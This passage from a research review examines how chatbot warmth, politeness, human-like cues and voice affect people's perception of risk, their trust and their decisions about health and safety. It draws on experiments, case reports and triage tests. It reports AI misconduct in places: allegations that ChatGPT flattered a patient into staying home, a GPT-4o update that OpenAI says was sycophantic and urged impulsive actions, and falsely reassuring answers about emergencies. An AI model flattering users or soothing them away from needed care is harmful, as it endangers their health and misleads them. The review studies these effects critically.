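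An earlier study, *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024), looked at hurricane preparation. In early 2024, 441 Black, Hispanic and white Florida residents chatted with a GPT-4 assistant for at least five minutes, imagining that forecasters expected a hurricane in the coming weeks. The assistant was either formal, like an official agency, or informal, with casual language and some emoji. Some Black and Hispanic participants used a version adapted to their community.

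Zhao and colleagues report that the formal chatbot seemed less friendly but more credible, and that people who found it credible felt better prepared and were more inclined to seek official information. They advise emergency agencies to use a mainly formal tone. The advice depends on a result that holds only among people who found the chatbot equally friendly. At a given level of friendliness, formality raised credibility by 0.58 points. But formality also lowered friendliness by 1.00 point, and each point of friendliness went with 0.45 points more credibility. Adding the two paths gives the overall effect:

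0.58 + (−1.00 × 0.45) = +0.13

Each additional point of credibility was associated with 0.19 points more preparedness, so formality would raise preparedness through credibility by only about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. That is a weak basis for choosing a tone, especially because the chatbot wrote its answers live, so the formal and informal versions may have given different facts.

"Preparedness" here meant feeling able to cope, as measured by statements such as "I know how to take proper actions". It didn't include practical steps such as buying water or finding out an evacuation route. In protection motivation theory, this falls mostly under coping, and a chatbot could make people feel able to cope without changing how dangerous they think a hurricane would be. Zhao and colleagues dropped the one questionnaire item about not feeling anxious as a hurricane approaches because it didn't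 fit well with the others. This is a hint that feeling prepared and feeling calm are different, and that researchers should measure them separately.

### Politeness, empathy and what people do next

Politeness had the largest effect on intentions in this group of studies. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot about two such plans, and the chatbot tried to change their mind. The direct version said things like "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite version asked whether they had considered something lighter. A third version expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself.

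Afterwards, participants described in their own words how the reply had affected their plans. A researcher who didn't know which version each participant had seen then sorted the answers.

| Chatbot's style | Reply had no effect | Would change their plan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52% | 11% |
| Polite | 27% | 33% |
| Slips and corrections | 40% | 22% |

The rest considered changing but did not commit to it. People who saw the direct version also felt angrier and more pressured than those who saw the polite one, as reactance theory predicts. One participant said the chatbot made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". A rating of perceived risk alone would have missed this reaction, because the participant still believed the advice.

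The effect of courtesy is probably smaller than the difference between 11 and 33 per cent. The direct messages only gave an order, while many of the polite ones added a reason, such as that a meal with vegetables would be healthier. The direct style was also unusually blunt. The plain answer to the user with the tight chest says "See a doctor today" but gives its reason first and doesn't tell the user off, so making it more polite might have much less effect. Some participants found the polite chatbot bland, and one said they would "probably just forget about it", which is worrying if the message concerns a symptom.

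Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, followed real behaviour for six weeks rather than asking about intentions towards imaginary pizzas. They built three WhatsApp coaches on GPT-4o to help inactive people exercise more. The first was instructed not to be empathetic, the second used the model's ordinary empathy, and the third looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and responded as health professionals do. Participants used each coach for two separate weeks, in different orders.

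Participants averaged 4,741 steps a day with the unempathetic coach, 5,217 with the ordinary one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one, and the differences were not significant. On average, they were also no more inclined to follow the empathetic coach's advice. However, their intentions improved faster with the most empathetic coach than with the unempathetic one, by an extra 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or nearly half a point over six weeks. Their confidence that they could follow the advice improved at the same rate.

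That would fit the idea that support helps people feel able to act. But the two trends only just reached significance, were among many comparisons, and rest on 13 people. Of the 33 who started, 16 dropped out before trying all three coaches. Participants also rated the three coaches as almost equally empathetic, with averages from 4.62 to 4.96. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy may work without people noticing it, but it may also have had no effect here.

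Warmth could also change risk indirectly, through what users tell the chatbot. If sympathy encouraged the user with the tight chest to mention that the pain had spread to an arm, the chatbot could give more urgent advice. *Health Inquiry with AI* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this by having 48 people in mainland China discuss imaginary health problems with chatbots that did or didn't express empathy. Empathy expressed in words made users' replies five or six Chinese characters longer. It didn't significantly change how often they asked questions, voiced worries, stated their own views or volunteered background.

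The type of health problem affected participants' responses far more than the chatbot's empathy did. Embarrassing symptoms prompted more questions, and mental health problems prompted more expressions of worry and more personal detail. Empathy may have had less effect because participants were playing a character and had no medical secrets of their own to hold back. Someone ashamed of a real symptom might respond more to a sympathetic chatbot, or might prefer one that felt less like a person.

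### When warmth would make people safer

The polite chatbot encouraged caution by making sensible advice more acceptable. The warm flood assistant, when it gave no personal references, also left people closer to the cautious view, because it made arguments against caution less persuasive. The quiz chatbot's warmth increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. None of these results is a good guide to whether warmth is safe in general, because that depends on both how warmth affects acceptance of the advice and what the advice is.

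Consider only users who really do need a doctor. Let *q* be the share of them whom the chatbot tells to see one, and suppose that it tells the rest to wait. If a warm tone raises acceptance of "see a doctor" by *u* percentage points and acceptance of "wait" by *v* points, then

change in the share who see a doctor = *q* × *u* − (1 − *q*) × *v*

Suppose warmth makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept a chatbot's advice, whether it rightly tells them to see a doctor or wrongly tells them not to. If the chatbot gives the right advice nine times in ten, 4 more people in every hundred see a doctor. If it is right only four times in ten, one fewer does. If warmth instead makes all advice 5 points less convincing, 4 fewer people in every hundred see a doctor when the chatbot is right nine times in ten. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can't judge a warm tone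 without knowing how good the advice is. Tone and accuracy may also be linked, since training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate.

In the worst case, a warm tone strengthens only comforting messages, as the doctor's warmth seemed to do in the skin-prick experiment. Then *u* is zero and *v* is not, so warmth can only reduce the number of people who see a doctor, even if the chatbot rarely tells them to wait.

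None of the experiments above tested warm and plain versions of both protective and soothing advice. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving each of the four versions to a different group facing a real but minor decision, such as whether to take up a free blood-pressure check, where going now and going in a few months are both reasonable. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in how attendance differs between the warm and plain versions.

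| If warmth... | Advice to go now | Advice to wait |
|---|---|---|
| strengthens whatever the advice is | More go now | Fewer go now |
| weakens whatever the advice is | Fewer go now | More go now |
| strengthens only comforting advice | No change | Fewer go now |
| lowers worry directly | Fewer go now | Fewer go now |
| makes going feel easier | More go now | More go now |

Two of these effects could occur together and partly cancel out, so the researchers would need to collect ratings of worry, likelihood and trust as well as record attendance. Suppose about half of each group would normally go now, and warmth moves attendance by 5 percentage points, in opposite directions for the two kinds of advice. The researchers would then need nearly 800 people in each of the four groups, about eight times as many as in the flood experiment, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that contrast.

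## Experiments that vary human-like identity, style and voice

A chatbot can seem human without being especially warm. Developers can give it a name, a face or a voice, or have it say "I", without changing the facts in its answers. Experiments confirm that these cues can make a chatbot seem more human, but few show that they change how risky its advice seems. Designers often hope the cues will increase users' trust, and critics worry that they will make bad advice seem safe.

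### A name, a photograph and a chatty style

Reani and colleagues' investment study tested all eight combinations of a human or machine-like name, picture and style. The chatty style raised average ratings of the adviser's human-likeness the most, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph raised them by 0.20, a borderline result, and the name by only 0.01. Some of the style's effect may have come from non-verbal signals, such as the dots that appear while a chatbot is "thinking". The adviser with all three human cues scored 0.57 points higher than the one with none and 0.65 points higher than the one with a human name and face but a mechanical style, so a name and face may add little when the style is mechanical.

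No cue detectably changed trust, so the conclusion that human-likeness reduces perceived risk rests on correlations among the ratings participants gave after the chat. As described earlier, human-likeness was linked to lower perceived risk through trust in competence, but also directly to higher perceived risk. Both links varied with how much participants said they knew about finance.

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Link with perceived risk through trust in competence | Direct link with perceived risk |
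|---|---|---|
| Low (2.3 out of 7) | −0.093 | +0.042 (not significant) |
| High (5.6 out of 7) | −0.060 | +0.161 |

Each figure is the change in perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, associated with a one-point increase in human-likeness. For people who knew little about finance, the negative link is more than twice as large as the positive one. For those who knew more, the positive link is larger, so they saw the advice as riskier when the adviser seemed more human. It is uncertain whether the direct link grows with knowledge, because the increase was not statistically significant in several of the models.

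In their abstract, Reani and colleagues write that human-likeness indirectly reduces perceived risk through both kinds of trust. Their results support this only for trust in competence. In the model that includes both, trust in goodwill went with slightly *more* perceived risk. Adding this path to the earlier calculation splits the same total three ways:

direct: +0.120

through trust in competence: 0.218 × (−0.359) ≈ −0.078

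through trust in goodwill: 0.401 × 0.105 ≈ +0.042

total: 0.120 − 0.078 + 0.042 = +0.084

Reani and colleagues suggest that friendliness may look like salesmanship in finance, or that a nearly human adviser may be unsettling. A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. Participants who rated their own financial knowledge higher also tended to rate the adviser as more human-like and its advice as riskier. The adviser's design can't explain why people who claimed more knowledge found it more human-like, because each person was randomly assigned a version.

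The adviser's design accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in how human it seemed, so almost all the variation behind the two paths came from other sources, such as differences between participants. Reani and colleagues studied perceived human-likeness because two people can experience the same chatbot differently. That is a reasonable subject for psychology, but the results are less useful to developers, who can choose only the chatbot's design.

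The direct test would be to compare perceived risk between the groups that chance created, and Reani and colleagues do not report one. They have the data for it. With roughly 630 people seeing each style, the comparison would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a point. The true effect could easily be smaller. Even if the path through trust in competence were entirely causal, replacing the most machine-like adviser with the most human-like one would lower perceived risk among people with little financial knowledge by about

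0.57 × 0.093 ≈ 0.05 points out of 7

### Seeming human and earning trust

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, directly tested whether human-like cues change perceived risk. They showed 2,165 American adults the same answers to 20 questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Half the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Separately, the answers opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

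Cohn and colleagues found that the voice made the system seem slightly more human and its answers more accurate. Neither the voice nor the word "I" had an overall effect on perceived risk, or on whether people said they would check the answer elsewhere. When the system used "I", risk ratings were lower for medication and higher for careers, with no obvious explanation. Reani and colleagues cite the study as showing "a clear effect of anthropomorphism on risk perception", which is a much stronger claim than the results support.

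The risk question may also have been a poor test. It asked how risky it would be *if the system got this information wrong*. A voice could make errors seem less likely without changing the ratings, because participants were asked to assume an error, and a wrong answer about a drug dose is equally dangerous in any voice.

In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (2026), Cohn, Cooper and colleagues tested the same cues on 1,530 adults from four generations. The voice again made the model seem more human-like and more accurate, and "I" again had no overall effect, according to the abstract on Google Research's website. The cues did not affect the generations differently, whereas Okoso, Yang and Baba had found that the tone of AI explanations influenced older users more.

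The best evidence on trust comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a name, used emoji and informal language, paused before replying, and showed empathy and interest in the user. The least human-like version was neutral and factual. Participants then played a trust game in which they decided how much real money to entrust to the AI.

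People rated the human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and wrote more to it, but they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions (*p* = 0.97). With about 600 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction, which makes this null result much more informative than most null results on tone.

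The average may hide differences between countries. In exploratory analyses, human-like design increased self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan a version with human-like appearance and style but no added warmth reduced it. These results need repeating because the researchers looked at several outcomes in each country. The conversations were also friendly and about food, so people had little reason to think about danger.

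All three main experiments found that people who saw the AI as more human also trusted it more, yet none found that the assigned cues increased overall trust.

| Experiment | Cues made the AI seem more human | People who found it more human trusted it more | Effect of cues on overall trust | Effect of cues on perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reani and colleagues | Yes, mainly style | Yes | None detected | Not reported |
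| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | Voice did, "I" did not | Yes | None detected | No overall effect |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None detected | Not measured |

We would expect this if, as suggested earlier, some people are more inclined than others both to see a machine as human and to trust it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also suggest that their cues failed to build trust because the cues did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent. Both explanations could be true.

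*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a smaller experiment, looked at decisions. People in Japan made 50 predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending or dating choices, with advice from three AIs at once. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people switched to the AIs' majority view. In the dating task, people with human-like advisers switched in 52 per cent of the cases where they had disagreed with the AIs, compared with 45 per cent for people with plain advisers. With only about 30 people in each group, the true switching rate with human-like advisers could plausibly be anywhere from 6 percentage points lower to 20 points higher than with plain ones. The researchers took the plain group from an earlier study, so they did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of adviser.

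### Two voices for the same diagnosis

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference*, tested voice on a task closer to the chest-tightness case. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard an AI's recommendation and chose again. Each person judged eight cases, for 648 trials in total. The recommendation matched the person's first choice in half of the trials and contradicted it in the rest.

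The researchers wrote the explanations in advance and had two synthetic voices read them. One was expressive, with audible breaths and the occasional "ähm" (German for "um"), and the other was flat, low and slightly slow. Participants rated the expressive voice as more human-like, warmer and more trustworthy, though they found both fairly artificial.

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by about one point out of seven. Contradiction lowered it by only 0.09 points on average, because the effect depended on whether people switched. Those who kept their diagnosis became less confident, while those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

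The AI's voice made no detectable difference to how its agreement or contradiction affected people's confidence and diagnoses. The result for confidence is fairly precise. The gap between the effects of agreement and contradiction differed by 0.05 points between the voices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.24. The result for changes of diagnosis is very imprecise. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared how much contradiction raised the odds of a change under each voice, and the ratio between the two voices was 3.66, with an interval from 0.34 to 38.99. The interval is this wide mainly because people changed their diagnosis only four times after the AI agreed with them.

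A simpler comparison uses only the contradictions, 162 for each voice. The margin of error on the difference in revision rates would be roughly 11 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a voice that led an extra one in ten people to abandon their own diagnosis.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that designers should pay more attention to what the AI recommends than to how human it sounds. Their results point that way, but the study changed the content much more than the voice. The AI's advice went from agreement to contradiction, which is about as large a change of content as an adviser can make, and few people would revise a diagnosis that the AI had just endorsed.

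The expressive voice may also have given mixed signals. In Howe and colleagues' skin-prick experiment, the provider used filler words to seem incompetent, and an "ähm" from a symptom checker might raise similar doubts. But participants rated the two voices as equally competent. If people rely on an adviser mainly because it seems competent, they had little reason to respond differently to these voices.

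The sample is another limitation. Sixteen people took part at a live event for a slice of pizza, and the rest came from the researchers' extended personal networks. About 85 per cent were under 35. Friends of friends may be unusually cooperative. Participants also had less to fear because they were judging a stranger's symptoms rather than their own.

The study did not measure perceived danger or ask whether the patient should see a doctor. It also didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so it can't show whether either voice increased overreliance. However, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues have published the cases and responses, so a small test of false reassurance would need no new participants. Doctors could rate how serious each diagnosis is, and researchers could then check whether either voice made people more likely to switch to a milder one.

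### The same financial advice in three styles

The clearest sign that an AI adviser's style can change perceived risk comes from a study that matched the content more closely, *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026). For each of eight financial decisions, it used three versions of the advice with the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation. The AI style was impersonal and analytical, with many "if–then" statements. The expert style sounded like a financial planner, and the peer style like someone on an internet forum describing their own experience.

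The 285 participants, all in the United States, each rated advice on four decisions. The table shows average differences on a seven-point scale, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones.

| Statement | Expert style compared with AI style | Peer style compared with AI style |
|---|---|---|
| Following the advice could put the person at financial risk | −0.33* | −0.05 |
| The advice acknowledges risks and uncertainties | −0.11 | −0.18* |
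| Someone with little financial knowledge could misunderstand it | −0.40* | −0.34* |
| The source seems knowledgeable | +0.18* | −0.17* |
| The advice is easy to read and follow | +0.41* | +0.47* |
| I would feel comfortable following it | +0.23* | +0.07 |

People thought the same recommendation was less likely to cause financial harm when it sounded like a planner's. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, a little under half the gap that Forth and colleagues found between parents' reactions to a hopeful doctor and a grim one. It was about as large when the advice had no source label, so the wording alone was enough to produce it.

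Sounding human was not enough to make advice seem safer. The peer style was full of first-person experience, yet people thought its advice was about as risky as the impersonal AI's and its source less knowledgeable. Seeming competent may matter more, which would fit the investment study, where trust in competence was linked to lower perceived risk. But the expert style was also easier to read than the AI style, and readability complicated the flood-budget experiment in the same way. Readability can't be the whole explanation, because the peer style was at least as readable as the expert style and didn't seem safer.

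How well people thought the advice acknowledged its risks did not match how risky they thought it was. They gave the AI and expert styles similar credit for acknowledging risk, but thought the AI-style advice was more likely to do harm. They gave the peer style less credit than the AI style, but thought its advice was about as likely to do harm. An answer can therefore include the right warnings and get credit for them without those warnings determining how safe the advice seems.

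Kapadia and colleagues also varied the label on the advice, which could be correct, missing or false. Putting a false "expert" or "online forum" label on AI-style advice lowered its rated risk of harm by 0.34 points, almost exactly as much as rewriting it in the expert style. However, the label's effect was not statistically significant, because comparing separate groups of people gave a less precise estimate. The study therefore can't show that labels matter less than style.

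The researchers checked by hand that the versions contained the same information, but the styles differed in structure and in how they presented the reasoning, as well as in tone. The AI-style answers compared options and exposure to risk, while the expert-style answers tied the decision to long-term goals. These differences in emphasis could count as either tone or content. The study also measured only what participants said they would do, and it did not compare sound advice with unsound advice. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that AI systems could borrow the expert style to close the gap in ratings, but if that style also makes bad advice seem safer, borrowing it would increase overreliance.

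The question about harm concerned advice risk. Some of the decisions involved expensive debts or savings concentrated in a single investment, where doing nothing may be the greater danger. The questionnaire did not measure how dangerous participants thought those debts or investments were. Someone who thinks it safe to follow the advice "sell some of these shares" may or may not see the shares themselves as more dangerous than before.

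## Case reports and records of real use

People in most of these experiments had little to lose. Case reports and chat logs show what people did when they were in danger themselves. But nobody assigned the tone in these cases, and a speaker who sounds calm has usually also said that things are fine, so researchers can't use these records to separate the effect of tone from the effect of content.

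Many people now consult a chatbot before deciding whether to seek care, when reassurance could matter most. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), which scores the next step that a chatbot's answer recommends, cites a 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent, or about 13 per cent of all adults, said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a clinician. The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. Questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

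Chatbots have so many users that some will delay care after talking to one, even if chatbots cause no delay on average. A few alarming cases therefore can't show the overall effect.

### L'Aquila

The best-known case of fatal reassurance involved officials in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. By early 2009, small tremors had been shaking the city for months. On 31 March, the national Civil Protection Department convened its expert risk commission there. In a television interview shortly before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were steadily discharging energy. When the interviewer asked whether everyone should have a glass of wine in the meantime, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. Six days later, an earthquake struck at night and killed more than 300 people.

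Many families in L'Aquila had a habit of going outdoors after a strong tremor. Two tremors shook the city in the hours before the earthquake, and some residents later testified that their relatives had stayed inside because of the official reassurance. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon who lost his wife and daughter, told Stephen Hall of the journal *Nature* in 2011 that the experts had deprived people of their fear of earthquakes.

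In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

De Bernardinis was wrong to claim that small tremors release energy and so make a large earthquake less likely. A cluster of them slightly raises the chance of one, though that chance usually stays low. His calm manner was a separate choice. He could have said just as calmly that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and that people should keep going outside after strong tremors. He could also have made the false claim gravely, without mentioning wine.

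Residents heard the claim and the tone together, so we can't tell from their testimony which kept them indoors. The claim alone gave them a reason to stay, because if each tremor releases energy, another tremor seems to reduce the danger. Vittorini's remark about lost fear fits the risk-as-feelings theory better, but a false claim can remove fear just as a soothing tone can. The witnesses were also explaining their decisions after a terrible loss, when it is hard to remember exactly what had persuaded them.

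### Delayed care after a chatbot's answer

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) is a case report that includes part of the patient's chat log. The patient, a man in his sixties, began seeing double after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who had performed it called the symptom a harmless after-effect, but told him to see a GP or go to an emergency department if it came back. When it did, he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. He then stayed at home for about 24 hours, until he had a third episode and called an ambulance. He had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting damage.

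The excerpt contains no sympathy, praise or emoji. ChatGPT confirmed that visual disturbance was possible, listed causes such as medication and blood pressure, and told him to inform his doctor. It ended by saying that the problem is usually temporary and goes away on its own. It did not mention stroke. That omission is a matter of content rather than tone, although the reassurance may have carried more weight because it came last.

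The man's question also shaped the answer. He was considering a stroke but didn't mention it to ChatGPT, and he told his doctors he had hoped for a milder explanation that would save him a trip to hospital. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, it said it could and advised seeking care without delay. The man might have found another reason to stay at home if ChatGPT had been less comforting, so the word "caused" in the report's title is too strong. But he didn't follow a doctor's instruction about what to do if the symptom returned. He called the chatbot's answer "precise and understandable" and the doctor's explanation partly incomprehensible, so clarity may have persuaded him more than warmth.

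A much warmer example remains an allegation. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), his groin pain turned out to be the onset of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him not to be troubled by "harmless sensations" and that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." When church members urged him to go to hospital, it allegedly replied that most people "simply don't understand" his recovery at home, Quartz (2026) reports. OpenAI says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

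Appeals to a user's faith are more intimate than the personal references in the flood experiment, but the content of the alleged advice was also dangerous. FindLaw reports that ChatGPT praised Winters's "recliner-based micro-recovery", and that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the immobility for the clot. If immobility did cause the clot, the same advice in a cold tone could have injured him just as badly, provided he had followed it for as long. The warmth may have helped keep him in the recliner, but this can't be determined from a complaint, which quotes only the messages that support the plaintiff's case.

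ChatGPT reassured Warren Tierney, who was later diagnosed with advanced cancer of the oesophagus, in a confident and friendly tone. According to The Logical Indian, a news site, it told him that cancer was "highly unlikely" and that he had "no red-flag symptoms". It also promised to "walk with you through every result that comes" and offered to buy him a Guinness if it was wrong. The site reports that his care was delayed by two months or more. Futurism's *License to Kill* reports that Tierney said he may have relied on ChatGPT too much, or may have felt that its reassurance was "more than likely right". His account sounds like an example of the confidence heuristic. The offer of a drink contains no medical information but works like a small bet on the diagnosis. However, "no red-flag symptoms" is a clinical claim, and a patient who believed it would have had a reason to wait whatever the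 tone.

*Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a man in Japan in his early sixties who had discomfort in his chest and neck, toothache and a cold sweat. He put these down to his teeth or to tiredness, and his home readings of pulse and blood pressure didn't alarm him. When he described the symptoms to a chatbot, it bluntly told him to contact emergency services immediately, and it gave the same instruction each time he asked again. His family called an ambulance 11 minutes after the symptoms began, and doctors opened the blocked artery within two hours of their onset.

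Ikeda and colleagues credit the answer's clear, imperative wording for the patient's decision to follow its advice. The wording certainly didn't provoke the resistance that reactance theory predicts for commands. But the answer also told him that his toothache might be an emergency, which he hadn't considered. A statement without a command, such as "These symptoms could mean a heart attack, and people who have them usually need an ambulance," might have worked equally well.

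### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Case reports start from a bad outcome or a near miss, so they can't show how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Researchers have to measure that by testing it on a fixed set of cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 this way. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, varied details such as race and sex, and collected 960 answers. Each answer had to give one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

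ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers (51.6 per cent) about clear emergencies. All 64 answers concerned either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A supplementary test used four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis.

| Emergency | Too little urgency, symptoms only | Too little urgency, test results included |
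|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 128 in all | |

The figure of 51.6 per cent therefore comes mostly from one asthma case. ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 65 per cent of answers about problems that people could monitor at home.

These were failures of content because the recommendation itself was wrong, but the quoted explanations were also soothing in places. One described the asthma attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now", and another described some of the ketoacidosis patient's blood results as fine, "which is reassuring". Such phrases could make a wrong recommendation more harmful by calming someone who would otherwise have ignored it. A graver tone might reduce the harm if it made the patient too worried to wait two days. No patients read the answers, so we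 can't tell from the test whether either happens.

Reassurance from other people could change ChatGPT Health's advice. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed in 13.3 per cent of answers when the prompt mentioned a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3 per cent when it didn't. Slightly more than half of all these changes were towards less urgent care. A user calmed by one soothing answer might describe the symptom more mildly the next time and so get milder advice, though nobody tested this.

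Other researchers think the test's format produced many of the errors. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave an asthma case to five general-purpose models. When GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models had to pick a letter from A to D, they chose emergency care in 0 to 24 per cent of trials. When they could answer in free text, they recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. This matters for tone because patients read sentences, and the letter a model picks in a test may not match what it would write to them.

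However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they used AI models to judge the free-text answers. ChatGPT Health's soothing explanations matched its choices, although having to pick a letter may have led it to justify its pick. OpenAI also objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

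A later test of respiratory questions found fewer errors of this kind. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that 4.7 per cent of ChatGPT-5.5's answers recommended too little urgency, compared with 9.3 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3 per cent for Grok 4.1. On high-risk questions, the figures were 8, 16 and 22 per cent respectively.

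### When users question an answer

Whether people notice such mistakes depends partly on how often they question what they read. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users questioned 28.7 per cent of these answers, by asking for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or by disputing the answer ("challenging"). After the rest, they carried on without visible doubt.

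Users checked hedged answers only a little more often. After allowing for topic, answer length and model, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10 per cent higher when the answer contained a hedge. If 8 in every 100 users would check an answer without a hedge, about 9 would check one with a hedge. Confident wording had no clear link with checking, but the ratio of challenging to accepting was 8 per cent higher when the wording was confident. Sah and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite, since their participants were less likely to pay for feedback on a confident adviser. That result can't be overturned using the logs, because nobody assigned the wording at random. For example, a model may use its most confident wording when it contradicts the user, and the user may argue back because of the contradiction.

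Answers also sounded better supported than they were. The researchers' software found appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9 per cent of the checkable answers, but a web address in only 1.3 per cent. In a small audit, about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms, which suggests the first figure should be about 21 per cent. Phrases like "research shows" can make a claim sound more certain without giving the reader a way to check it.

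The study has an important gap for questions about danger because it includes only answers to which the user replied. It leaves out anyone who read "this is probably a strained muscle" and closed the window, whether or not they then went to hospital. Users who checked a claim elsewhere without saying so count as accepting it. The study also has no separate category for health.

Interviews can show some of what the logs miss. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, a 43-year-old woman said AI answers about her pain during chemotherapy had calmed her when she couldn't reach her doctor. Another patient asked AI about headaches and diarrhoea "instead of constantly disturbing my physician". Such relief is valuable if the symptom is an ordinary side effect, but it could delay urgent treatment if the symptom is a sign of infection. In that case, a transcript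 that ended with a grateful message would still look like a success.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that a very large number of people were using. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

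OpenAI released the update after its automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a release.

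OpenAI says the GPT-4o update not only added warmth but also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so the content of the answers changed along with their tone. OpenAI raised concerns about risky behaviour but published no figures on whether users took more risks during the few days the update was live. Complaints about GPT-4o's reassurance continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. The conversation about groin pain in Winters's lawsuit took place in July 2025, more than two months after the withdrawal.

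OpenAI's user trial compared the two versions among people with real problems, which almost no experiment on tone has done, but it missed the chance to measure the effect on their decisions. It looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which show whether people liked the flattering version but not whether someone with a tight chest who used it was less likely to see a doctor.

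## Tests of whether models can change tone without changing content

In most of the experiments on readers, researchers prepared the answers in advance and tried to keep the facts the same. Developers can't do this when they train a chatbot on friendly examples or instruct it to be friendly, because it then writes millions of new answers that nobody checks. If a model that has learned to write "I'm sorry you had such a rotten morning" also becomes more likely to write "rest and see how you feel next week", its users get different advice as well as a different tone.

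### Training models to sound warm

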